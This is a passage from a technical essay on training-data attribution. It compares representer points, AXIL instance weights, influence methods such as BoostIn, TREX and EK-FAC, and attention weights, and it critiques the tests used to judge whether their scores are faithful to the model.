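The first example's representer value is negative because its target is below the prediction, so the example lowers the output. Its instance weight is positive, which correctly implies that raising the target would raise the prediction. Both values are correct, but a reader who mistakes the negative representer value for a negative instance weight would conclude that raising the target lowers the prediction.

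The one-unit network has only one training example, so any difference between the methods there comes from what they measure.

| Method | Number for the example | Multiplied by | Product | Implied effect of raising the target by 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacobian | 1 | Target, 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Last-layer ridge weight | 2/3 | Target, 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Representer point | 1 | Similarity, 2 | 2 | None given |

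Yeh and colleagues call examples with positive values excitatory and those with negative values inhibitory. In one of their cases, a network labels a photo of an antelope as a deer. The most inhibitory training images contain antelopes alongside other animals but are labeled as the other animal, which is useful to know when cleaning the data.

They also flipped 40% of the labels in a set of automobile and horse photos and simulated a user who checked examples from largest coefficient to smallest. This recovered as many wrong labels as influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving an example slightly more weight in training. This makes sense because a mislabeled example usually has a large error and therefore a large coefficient. The result is weaker evidence that the values explain particular predictions, because an example's coefficient is the same for every new case, so one with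 a large error can rank highly in many explanations.

For a network trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to imitate the original outputs. On the image classifier VGG-16, this took less than a minute, and the refitted outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the originals on both training and test images. But the refitting replaces the labels with the original network's outputs, so each example's coefficient is proportional to the remaining difference between the two networks' probabilities on that example. A mislabeled example would therefore have a coefficient near zero if both networks reproduced its wrong label equally well.

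### Many coefficients for the same last layer

In the two-example case, the last layer's only coefficient is 16.67, and any two representer coefficients that sum to 16.67 produce it. We could put 16.67 on the first example and zero on the second. In general, with d numbers in the last hidden layer and N training examples, the representer coefficients for each output satisfy d equations in N unknowns. If that layer has 512 numbers and there are 50,000 training images, we can therefore choose at least 49,488 of the coefficients for each output freely.

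This is a harder version of the trivial-solution problem. The weights on Nigeria and Myanmar reproduced one prediction, and testing a different target vector would have revealed the failure. But alternative representer coefficients produce the same last layer, so they give the same output for every input. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, prove that for similarity scores in general, a change to the coefficients leaves the whole function unchanged if multiplying the table of similarities between training examples by that change gives zero.

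Changing the targets doesn't settle the matter either. In the two-example case, the prediction at a feature of 1 is (y_1 + y_2)/3. A rule that always gives the first example a coefficient of (y_1 + y_2)/3 and the second a coefficient of zero reproduces this prediction for every target vector, but the instance weights can only be 1/3 and 1/3.

The slope of the loss selects one set of coefficients, −6.67 and 23.33. Tsai and colleagues choose the slope because it measures how sensitive the loss is to the prediction. Another reason to choose it is that each coefficient then comes from that example's own term in the equation for the stationary point. This is a good argument, but it relies on how the network trained. *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples* (Iwata and Yoshikawa, 2021) keeps the same formula for the output but fits the coefficients as free numbers, so they no longer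 come from the examples' terms in that equation.

### Generalized representers

Tsai and colleagues extend the idea to any explanation of the form α_j × similarity. They prove that an explanation has this form, with a continuous and well-behaved similarity score, exactly when it satisfies five axioms. A separate axiom, efficiency, requires the contributions to sum to the prediction.

The axioms don't determine which similarity score to use. Tsai and colleagues discuss scores based on the last layer, on the derivatives of the whole network and on influence functions. If the network's function isn't exactly a sum of the chosen similarities, they fit the closest function that is. The explanation then describes the fitted function, which only approximates the network.

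One axiom requires an example's contribution to change continuously with the new case. That is reasonable for a smooth network, but the correct weights for a tree violate it. In the one-split tree, the fourth example contributes nothing when x is just below 2.5 and 20 when x is just above it. Another axiom says that an example with no effect on its own prediction must have no effect on any other prediction, which rules out the exact weights for out-of-bag forest predictions. The axioms are therefore not a general test of whether weights are right.

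Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use a similar sum for recession forecasts from models trained with log-loss. They fit the coefficients directly by gradient descent and report each month's contribution instead of a weight on its label. The contributions add up in log-odds, but how much each one changes the probability depends on the order in which they are added. Starting from 50%, a contribution of 2 in log-odds raises the probability to 88%, and a second contribution of 2 raises it only to 98%. If the months are added in chronological order, the earlier of these two equal contributions looks almost four times as large as the later one. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found this distortion manageable and still plot probabilities, because people discuss recession risk in those terms.

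*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), which studies a network trained to recognize individual gorillas, describes DualXDA, a representer method that uses a support vector machine as a stand-in for the model. The usual loss for such a machine has a slope of zero for examples that it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin, so those examples have coefficients of zero and the explanation is shorter.

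Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, apply the frozen-feature idea to tabular foundation models. These are pretrained networks that read a table of labeled examples together with a new case and make a prediction without any further training. Because the parameters never change, methods that trace an example's effect on them have nothing to trace. Benihaddadene and colleagues instead take the network's internal representation m of each row, fit a ridge regression from these representations to the labels, and score example i's effect on case q as

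s = (m_q H⁻¹ m_i)(r_q·r_i)

In this formula, H is M′M + λI, M is the table of representations, and r lists a row's errors, one per class. The first factor is the ridge regression's instance weight for example i. The second converts an effect on the prediction into an effect on its loss.

The method treats the representations as fixed, but they depend on the other examples in the table and on their labels, so removing one example would change them all. Benihaddadene and colleagues found that with 4,096 examples this change was about 0.5% of the size of the representation. The ridge regression also replaces everything the network does after the chosen layer. In TabICLv2, one of the two networks they studied, that includes all the layers that perform in-context learning.

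Across 38 data sets, the rank correlation between the scores and the actual effects of removing each example was 0.79 for a network called TabDPT and 0.67 for TabICLv2. The 0.67 is for scores of each example's effect on its own prediction. For effects on other cases, which an explanation of a new prediction depends on, TabICLv2's correlation was only 0.33.

### Networks that predict by averaging labels

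Another option is to change the model so that it predicts by taking a weighted sum of training labels. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2019) keeps a network's layers but replaces its softmax, the usual final step that turns scores into probabilities. The network places each input in a space where dissimilar inputs are farther apart. Each training example gets a weight that falls rapidly with its distance from the new case, and the probability of a class is the share of the total weight on examples with that label.

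These weights are exact for any set of labels as long as the learned space is held fixed. Card and colleagues compared the classifier with a softmax network of the same size on nine data sets. They also checked how often the predicted class stayed the same when they used only the few nearest examples.

| Data set | Softmax accuracy | Averaging accuracy | Same class, nearest 1 | Same class, nearest 10 | Same class, nearest 100 |
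| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Covertype | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Lending Club | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Subjectivity | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.869 | 0.866 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
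| IMDB | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Amazon | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The loss of accuracy was negligible except on Covertype, where it was 1.4 percentage points. Each pass through the training data took about 50% longer.

Ten examples are usually enough to guess the class, but for most test cases, a substantial proportion of the training examples would have to be counted before the rest could no longer change the answer. On the Stack Overflow task, which sorts questions into 20 topics, even the nearest 100 examples give a different class in 11% of cases.

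The shares also don't show how close the examples are, because they sum to one even when every training example is far away. A classifier of this kind trained on pictures of clothing still tends to give confident probabilities when shown handwritten digits. Card and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the weights before they are divided by their total. In one case the classifier correctly identified a pair of wide-legged trousers, a rare style in the training data. The nearest images looked similar, but their low weights were a reason to be skeptical of the prediction.

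Card and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to explain why the network gives the training examples the weights it does. The weights account exactly for the last step of the prediction, but the learned space is as hard to interpret as in an ordinary network.

### Wrapper boxes

Su and colleagues leave the trained network unchanged and put a simpler classifier, which they call a wrapper box, on top of its last hidden layer. They try a vote among the nearest neighbors, a decision tree, and a method that groups the training examples into two or three clusters and uses the majority label of the nearest cluster.

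They tested the wrappers on two datasets. ToxiGen has 9,900 statements that people labeled as toxic or not, and e-SNLI has 569,033 pairs of sentences labeled by whether one follows from the other. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the original language model.

| Task and language model | Original accuracy | Nearest neighbors | Decision tree | Clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
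| ToxiGen, BART | 80.85% | +0.74 | +0.32 | −0.96 |
| ToxiGen, DeBERTa | 82.77% | +0.96 | −0.22 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen, Flan-T5 | 81.38% | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| e-SNLI, BART | 90.28% | +0.11 | −0.92 | −2.82 |
| e-SNLI, DeBERTa | 91.75% | −0.77 | +0.18 | −0.84 |
| e-SNLI, Flan-T5 | 90.85% | −0.62 | +0.01 | −0.12 |

With DeBERTa, the decision tree has almost the same accuracy on ToxiGen as the original model, because it catches fewer toxic statements (62%, down from 74%) but also raises fewer false alarms. The two models are therefore not equivalent for content moderation, despite their similar accuracy.

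The examples explain the wrapper's decision, not the original network's, as Su and colleagues state explicitly. The two decisions can differ, so an organization can give these explanations truthfully only if it uses the wrapper to make its decisions.

Su and colleagues used DeBERTa's features to search for training examples whose removal would change a decision. For the nearest-neighbor wrapper, they always found such a set, with a median size of 211 examples on ToxiGen and 77.5 on e-SNLI. Changing the cluster wrapper's decisions took a median of 6,377 examples on ToxiGen, which is most of the training set, and 140,523 on e-SNLI, even though this wrapper compares a case with only two or three cluster centers. For the tree, the search looked only within one leaf, so it succeeded for just 12% of cases on ToxiGen and 3% on e-SNLI. When it did succeed, it needed only 24 and 89 examples, respectively.

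These removals don't change the features, because the language model had already learned from all the training data, including the examples that the search removed. A person could therefore have 211 statements removed and get a different decision, but the wrapper would still use features that those statements helped to shape.

### Training a network to need fewer examples

Iwata and Yoshikawa try to make short explanations possible by changing how the network trains. They jointly train two models that share hidden layers. One makes predictions through an ordinary last layer. The other explains them with the representer formula, using a free coefficient for each training example and class. The training objective rewards accurate predictions and agreement between the two models, and penalizes nonzero coefficients.

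They tested this on three small data sets (214 pieces of glass, 946 vehicle silhouettes and 2,310 image segments) and on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photos. The predictions were about as accurate as those of a network trained normally. When the explanation used few examples, the two models agreed more often than they did when the explanation model was fitted after training.

Iwata and Yoshikawa call this agreement faithfulness, but it requires only that both models give the highest score to the same class, which is an even easier test than reproducing a number. The coefficients don't have to come from the slopes of the training loss. The formula also doesn't contain the examples' labels, so a photo labeled "cat" can have a positive coefficient for "dog".

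They also tried using the explanation model to make the predictions. Agreement was then perfect by definition, but accuracy was low when the model had only a few examples to work with. Using two models restores the accuracy, but the short list of examples then only imitates the model that makes the predictions.

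## Testing whether the weights are faithful

Reconstruction is the test that takes the least computation, but it can only rule weights out. If someone offers weights as an exact decomposition and the sum doesn't match the prediction, the claim is false and no other test is necessary.

Many methods for scoring training examples aren't meant to decompose a prediction, so it isn't a flaw if their scores don't add up to it. Some of these methods give scores that add up to something else. TracIn, a method for neural networks, tracks the loss on one case (a measure of the model's error on it) during training. In its idealized form, each training step uses a single example, and that example is credited with the resulting change in loss. As Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) explain in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, the credits add up to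 exactly the total reduction in loss. But moving credit from one example to another wouldn't change the total, so checking it is no better a test than checking reconstruction.

### What the competing methods measure

The main alternatives to AXIL for boosted trees are LeafInfluence, BoostIn and TREX. LeafInfluence and BoostIn, like influence functions, estimate the effect of giving a training example slightly more weight. TREX decomposes the prediction of a second model that imitates the trees.

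Giving an example more weight can affect a prediction quite differently from raising its target. The one-split tree predicts 35 at x = 3 by averaging the targets 30 and 40, whose examples each have an instance weight of 0.5. But counting the 40 slightly more raises the average, while counting the 30 slightly more lowers it.

In this tree, the effect of giving an example extra weight is its instance weight times its residual, which is its target minus its fitted value. This is 0.5 × 5 for one example and 0.5 × −5 for the other. The same relation holds for least squares and ridge regression, and for any model trained to the minimum of a smooth squared-error objective, with the target-response Jacobian in place of the instance weights. An example that the model fits perfectly therefore has no influence in this sense, however large its instance weight.

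Most influence methods go one step further and report the effect on the case's loss, which depends on the case's actual outcome. The table uses half the squared error as the loss.

| Change to the one-split tree, split fixed | Example with target 30 | Example with target 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise its target by 1: change in prediction | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Add weight: change in prediction, per unit | −2.5 | +2.5 |
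| Add weight: change in loss if the outcome is 37, per unit | +5 | −5 |
| Add weight: change in loss if the outcome is 33, per unit | −5 | +5 |
| Remove it: change in prediction | +5 | −5 |

If the outcome is exactly 35, small changes in weight have no first-order effect on the loss, and both examples get a score of zero. Every number in the table is correct, so a ranking based on one row doesn't show that a ranking based on another is wrong.

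LeafInfluence keeps the splits fixed and traces the effect of the extra weight through the whole sequence of trees. A changed leaf value changes the errors passed to the next tree, which changes that tree's leaf values, and so on. This takes so much computation that Brophy and colleagues found it slower than retraining the model from scratch.

BoostIn, their adaptation of TracIn, is over 10,000 times faster because it leaves out these knock-on effects. It counts only the trees in which the training example and the case share a leaf. In the earlier model with two boosted trees, the first training example never shares a leaf with the third, so BoostIn gives it a score of zero for the third example's prediction, even though its instance weight for that prediction is 1/48.

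*TREX* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) applies representer points to trees by fitting a kernel model in which two examples are similar if they land in the same leaves or in leaves with similar outputs. It chooses the settings that make the kernel model's predictions correlate best with the trees' predictions on held-out data. The training examples' scores add up to the kernel model's prediction, which can differ from the trees' prediction.

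### Changing the targets

Geertsema and Lu tested AXIL, BoostIn and TREX on 20 regression data sets, with boosted models of 100 trees. For each data set they picked 30 training examples and up to 50 test cases. They raised each training example's target by one standard deviation, kept the trees' structure fixed, and compared the change in each test prediction with the change implied by each method's scores. The correlation between the two changes was 1.000 for AXIL on every data set. It averaged about 0.67 for TREX and about 0.28 for BoostIn.

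AXIL was certain to score 1.000 because Geertsema and Lu use the AXIL weight times the change in the target as the correct answer, so the test compares AXIL with itself. Even weights from faulty code would have scored 1.000. An independent test would change the target, recalculate the leaf values with the same leaves, and compare the new predictions with the old ones. Correct weights would still score 1.000, but the score would then be evidence that they are correct.

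The results for the other methods are more informative, because they show how wrong it would be to read those methods' scores as sensitivities to targets. For TREX, the correlation ranges from 0.13 on a data set of forest fires to 0.98 on one of computer activity, and for BoostIn it ranges from 0.02 to 0.69.

BoostIn's correlation is low partly because of the units of its scores. Each score includes the error on the test case as a factor, so its sign depends on whether the model's prediction was too high or too low. Geertsema and Lu pool all the test cases before calculating the correlation, which mixes the two signs.

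Brophy and colleagues had already published a way to adapt such scores to changed targets. They treat the change as removing the old example and adding one with the new target, and subtract the second score from the first. In the one-split tree, extra weight on the third example changes the prediction at a rate of −2.5 when its target is 30 and −0.5 when its target is 34. The difference is 2, which is exactly how much the prediction rises. With many trees, BoostIn would still miss the knock-on effects. Geertsema and Lu don't mention this adjustment when they describe their test, so BoostIn might do considerably better with it.

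Better evidence that target sensitivities are useful comes from an experiment that didn't include AXIL. Brophy and colleagues changed the labels of the top-ranked 0.1% to 2% of training examples, retrained the model, and measured how much the loss on the test case rose. LeafRefit, which recalculates every leaf value with the edited label, performed best, even though it keeps the splits fixed and retraining could change them. For a model trained with squared error, the change in prediction that LeafRefit computes is exactly the AXIL weight times the change in the target. This evidence is indirect, though, because most of the data sets were for classification, and boosted models trained with log-loss have no exact instance weights.

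### Removing examples and retraining

Geertsema and Lu's second test is more demanding. For up to 100 test cases per data set, they ranked the training examples by the absolute size of their scores and removed the top 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% in turn. After each removal they retrained the model from scratch and recorded how much the prediction changed in either direction. The result is the average change over the five removals, in the units of the target.

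AXIL had the highest average on 14 of the 20 data sets, and on 18 it was either the best or not significantly worse than the best. It was significantly better than every other method on only 5, and BoostIn was on 2. On the other 13, the difference between AXIL and at least one competitor was not significant. The table shows five of the data sets.

| Data set | AXIL | BoostIn | TREX | LeafInfluence | Random removal |
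| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Titanic | 13.99 | 7.16 | 9.75 | 6.28 | 1.33 |
| Forest fire | 19.43 | 17.08 | 17.47 | 16.79 | 5.86 |
| Boston | 1.81 | 1.59 | 1.51 | 1.39 | 0.67 |
| Cars | 1,575 | 1,632 | 1,739 | 1,300 | 373 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.359 | 0.429 | 0.335 | 0.269 | 0.061 |

Geertsema and Lu play down AXIL's two clear losses, on energy efficiency and grid stability, because the predictions moved little in absolute terms, which they take to mean that no method found strongly influential examples. But the movements may be small only because the target has a small scale. The loss on energy efficiency is real, since BoostIn moved the predictions there seven times as far as random removal did. AXIL's ratio was only 2.7 on Boston, which Geertsema and Lu count among the data sets with highly influential examples.

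They also describe LeafInfluence as the weakest competitor throughout. It was too slow to run on data sets with more than 2,000 examples. On the 14 data sets where it ran, it had the lowest average of the four methods on 11 and beat TREX on the other 3.

Geertsema and Lu state plainly that AXIL weights aren't meant to measure the effect of removing an example. Suppose a leaf holds four examples with targets of 20, 30, 40 and 50 and predicts their average, 35. All four have an instance weight of 0.25, but removing the 50 lowers the prediction to 30, while removing the 40 lowers it only to 33.3. The weights identify the right leaf but don't distinguish among the examples in it. AXIL's good results therefore show that its rankings are useful for a second purpose, not that the weights are correct, and poor results wouldn't have shown the weights to be wrong.

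The same leaf shows how the choice of protocol can affect the comparison. Brophy and colleagues, whose removal test Geertsema and Lu adapted, rank examples by how much each one reduces the loss on the test case, from most helpful to most harmful. If the case's actual outcome is above 35, the two most helpful examples are the 50 and the 40, and removing both lowers the prediction to 25. If the examples are ranked by absolute influence instead, the top two are the 50 and the 20, and removing both leaves the prediction at 35 because their effects cancel.

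Geertsema and Lu ranked scores by absolute size because they wanted to explain the prediction rather than the loss, which is reasonable. But BoostIn's scores are often negative, so the effects of its top-ranked examples can cancel out. Also ranking each competitor's scores by sign would show how much of AXIL's lead depends on the protocol.

### Why the exact effect of one removal misleads about many

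Brophy and colleagues compared eight methods on 22 data sets, using four boosting programs. When they removed training examples to raise the loss on a single test case, LeafRefit ranked highest, followed by BoostIn and LeafInfluence, which performed about equally well. BoostIn was best or tied for best in most of the other tests. Leave-one-out, which removes one example, retrains the model completely and records the change in loss, did only slightly better than choosing examples at random, even though researchers often call it the gold standard.

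Leave-one-out finds the single most influential example because it measures the effect of each deletion directly. On average, though, removing the two examples it ranked highest raised the loss less than removing only the first. Brophy and colleagues attribute this to changes in the trees' structure. Deleting one example can move a split, which can change a prediction substantially, but that change may disappear when a second example is deleted.

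The one-split tree is an extreme case. Without the example at x = 3, any split between 2 and 4 fits the remaining data equally well. A program that puts the split halfway, at 3, and sends ties to the left would predict 15 for a case at x = 3, whereas a slightly lower split would give 40. With the halfway split, the leave-one-out score would show a fall of 20 points, mostly because of where the program happens to put its splits.

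Recalculating the scores after each deletion improved every method, but leave-one-out still fell behind BoostIn and LeafRefit as more examples were deleted. Brophy and colleagues conclude that keeping the splits fixed gives better estimates for groups of examples, because it focuses the estimates on the examples most similar to the case being predicted. AXIL also keeps the splits fixed, which probably explains much of its success in a test it wasn't designed for.

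Related examples can also have a total effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note in their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. If two records are near-duplicates, removing either one may barely change the prediction, while removing both changes it a great deal. So a test that removes groups can't settle a claim about single examples.

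### Randomizing the model

Another kind of test checks whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) scored every training example for each of 500 test cases, first with a trained model and then with a randomly parameterized one, and compared the two rankings for each case. A rank correlation near one means the explanation would have been much the same whatever the model had learned.

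They applied this test to 14 measures of relevance between a training example and a test case, on six data sets of images, text and tables. They also checked how often the top-ranked training example belonged to the class the model had predicted, and how often it shared the test case's hidden subclass.

| Measure of relevance | Randomization test | Same class | Same subclass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
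| Distance between inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine of loss gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Distance between inputs has to fail this test because it doesn't use the model. The cosine over all hidden layers also fails because its rankings hardly change when training is undone, probably since even an untrained network places similar inputs close together in its early layers.

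Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of loss gradients, partly because it scored almost perfectly on their class tests. But they designed those tests to measure plausibility. If a mislabeled photo influenced a prediction most, a faithful explanation would rank it first and fail the test. Influence functions scored badly mainly because they ranked the same few training examples, which had very large gradients, highly for every test case. That makes them poor at finding similar examples, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about influence.

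The randomization test catches some of the trivial solutions to reconstruction. Smallest-norm weights fail it because they are proportional to the targets. For any two models that make positive predictions on data with positive targets, they rank the training examples identically, giving a rank correlation of exactly one. But a program could pass by drawing new random weights for each model and adjusting the last one so that the weighted sum of the targets equals the prediction, since the correlation would then be near zero. Passing therefore shows only that something about the explanation changes with the model.

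### Predicting the results of retraining a network

Removing the top-ranked examples tests only the top of a ranking. For large networks, the standard test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which uses random subsets of the training data instead. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) set out the procedure in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*:

1. Draw many random subsets, typically half of the training data each.
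2. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples in it. This is the method's prediction of how the retrained model's output will compare with the outputs from other subsets.
3. Retrain the model on each subset, several times if possible, and average its outputs for the case.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the averages, and then average it over many cases.

Because the LDS uses ranks, it ignores scale. Doubling every influence score would leave it unchanged, so a high LDS doesn't mean that the predicted changes are the right size. The test also takes a lot of computation. Vary and colleagues retrained an image classifier 12,000 times and GPT-2, a small language model, 8,000 times to build their reference data.

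EK-FAC makes influence functions practical for large networks by approximating the second derivatives they require. On GPT-2, averaging its scores over ten models gave a correlation of 0.464. This is far better than chance, but it leaves most of the variation between subsets unexplained.

### Noise between training runs

Retraining a network on the same data with a different random seed gives different outputs, and no method can predict that variation from the data. It therefore lowers the score of even a perfect method. If λ is the variance due to the random seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and each subset gets R training runs, the correlation shrinks to

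measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Vary and colleagues estimated λ for three networks. Putting the median estimates into the formula gives the highest correlation that could be expected from a perfect method.

| Network and data | λ | 1 run per subset | 5 runs | 20 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT, QNLI questions | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
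| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A near-perfect method could therefore score only 0.45 on the image classifier with one run per subset. On GPT-2, EK-FAC scored 0.464 with five runs per subset, and correcting for noise raises that only to about 0.48, so most of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from the method itself.

The correction needs as few as two runs per subset. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from the difference between runs on the same subset, then subtract it before calculating the correlation. On CIFAR-10, two runs with this correction left less bias than a plain average of 20 runs. The correction could also reproduce the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

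Removal tests on networks need similar care. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) retrains GPT-2 with two kinds of control. One removes nothing, which shows how much the results vary when the data stay the same. The other removes the same number of examples at random, which shows how much losing any data matters.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the noise by predicting how one particular model would have turned out with different data, rather than how newly trained models would behave on average. It keeps the model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples the same, which removes the random variation and makes a perfect prediction possible in principle. Predicting how one model would have changed is also usually more relevant to explaining a prediction that model has already made.

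Their method calculates the derivative of the model's output with respect to the weight of every training example, working backward through the entire training run. To test its predictions, they retrained the model without random 1% subsets of the data. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

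This comparison probably favors MAGIC, much as the target test favors AXIL, because the older methods aim to predict an average over many runs. But MAGIC's own scores come from actual retraining, so they could have been low. They show that a derivative can almost perfectly predict the effect of removing examples, at least for small random sets. This requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to changes in the weights of examples. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard procedures don't, and may need to be modified first.

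The other obstacle is the amount of computation, since MAGIC requires a separate backward pass through training for every prediction. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by measuring a combination of predictions in each pass and estimating the individual scores from a limited number of passes. The best combinations depend on the test, because minimizing the total squared error in the scores favors predictions with large scores, whereas the LDS counts every prediction equally. The paper therefore presents two methods, one for each goal.

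### Facts with a known source

Another way to test attribution is to teach a model something it could have learned from only one source. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. They then asked the model about each fact in a new format and checked whether attribution methods ranked the documents that taught that fact above the rest.

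With one document per fact, TRAK, a widely used approximation to influence functions, found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC's score fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents written in the same format as the question reduced TRAK's score almost to zero.

Yu and colleagues found that the evidence in a document is concentrated in a few words, while the usual methods average over the whole text. The usual loss dilutes that evidence further, because its gradient for each word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that word. A fact the model has learned confidently therefore contributes almost nothing. Removing that factor and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a separate benchmark, removing the factor also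 improved results in actual retraining by up to 4.9 times.

BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, did well in the original comparison because the invented names appear in both the questions and the documents. It would fail any randomization test, so finding the right source isn't enough to show that a method reflects the model. The comparison is more useful for revealing a method's flaws, which it does when the method misses the only documents that could have taught the model a fact.

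*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes the more practical standard of judging attribution by whether it improves decisions about what to train on. This is sensible for someone choosing data, but a faithful method could score worse than an unfaithful one because, as the paper also notes, the examples with the most influence so far need not be the best ones to use next.

### A checking procedure

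Once the claimed quantity is written down, including what stays fixed, each claim has its own test.

| Claimed quantity | Matching test | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact decomposition of a prediction | Add up weight × target for many predictions | Any difference beyond rounding |
| Effect of a changed target, structure fixed | Replace all the targets with random numbers and recalculate the leaf values in the same leaves | The new prediction differs from the new weighted sum |
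| Effect of a small change in a target, with retraining | Change the target slightly and retrain with the same seed | The prediction moves by a different amount |
| Effect of removing one example | Remove it and retrain with several seeds | The average change differs clearly from the score |
| Effect of removing groups | Retrain on random subsets and calculate the LDS | A score far below the ceiling set by noise |
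| The examples that matter most as a group | Remove them and retrain, with random removal and no removal as controls | No more change than random removal causes |

Two precautions apply to every row. Whoever produces the scores should commit to them before seeing the random targets or subsets. Anyone using a correlation should also compare the sizes of the predicted and actual changes, because the correlation can be one even if every score is ten times too large.

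The randomization test is a useful extra check when the scores come from software whose workings are unclear. For trees, random splits are the nearest equivalent to random parameters. If randomizing the model barely changes the ranking of training examples, the software probably isn't using the model to compute the scores.

For Brazil, the whole check takes seconds. The AXIL weights and the weights on Nigeria and Myanmar both pass the first test. The analyst then replaces the 29 smoking rates with random numbers and runs them through the same three trees, starting from the average of the new numbers. The AXIL weights will reproduce the new prediction, and the weights on Nigeria and Myanmar almost certainly won't. To claim that Brazil's prediction would change without Nigeria in the data, the analyst would also need to delete Nigeria and refit the trees.

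## The same problem with attention weights and feature scores

The weights on Nigeria and Myanmar are wrong because the trees never used them. Attention weights can't be wrong in that way, because a neural network calculates them during each prediction and multiplies its internal vectors by them. Anyone with access to the network can read them off. Still, researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain anything, and the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* notes that different ways of measuring this have given conflicting answers.

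In the classifiers that started the dispute, the network turns each word of a text into a hidden vector h_t, which is a list of numbers. It also gives each word an attention weight α_t. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the network uses them to average the hidden vectors:

h = α_1 h_1 + α_2 h_2 + … + α_T h_T

The last layer multiplies this average by a list of coefficients and converts the result into a probability. Papers often show the weights as a heatmap over the text, which can lead readers to see the most strongly colored words as the reasons for the prediction.

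For a yes-or-no question, the last layer effectively reduces each hidden vector to one number. Suppose those numbers are −1, −3 and −5 for a three-word review, and the attention weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The weighted average is −3, which the network converts into a 5% probability that the review is positive. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 also give −3, although they assign zero weight to the word that had the most attention. A typical review in IMDb, a standard collection of movie reviews, has 179 words, so 177 of its weights are free in the same sense as the country weights.

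### Searching for other attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested how much of this freedom exists in trained networks. Their tasks included classifying texts, answering questions about news articles, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the networks were BiLSTMs, which process a text in both directions, so each word's hidden vector can contain information about all the other words.

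Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how sensitive the output is to the word, and the change in output when the word is deleted. The rank correlation between attention and the gradient was 0.37 on IMDb and 0.20 on questions about CNN articles. In a simpler network, where each hidden vector depends on only one word, the correlations were about 0.65 and 0.48. They suspect that the correlations are lower with the BiLSTM because it mixes words, so a weight on the fifth hidden vector is not a weight on the fifth word.

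Next, they randomly shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the change in output. The network gave one negative movie review a 1% probability of being positive, and the median change in that probability was 0.6 percentage points.

Finally, they searched for the most different attention weights that kept the output within 0.01 of the original, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights on entirely separate words. For many texts, the difference was close to the maximum. In the negative review, attention could move from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When the network classified a patient as diabetic, usually from a few telltale words, moving the attention did change the output.

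Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, but that doesn't follow from the search. The one-split tree also has other weights that reproduce its prediction, and its own weights are still correct. Two explanations also don't always compete. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) shows that a prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of features. For example, a model might label a review negative if it contains "awful" or "waste". If a review contains both, either word is enough for the label, so deleting only one doesn't change it.

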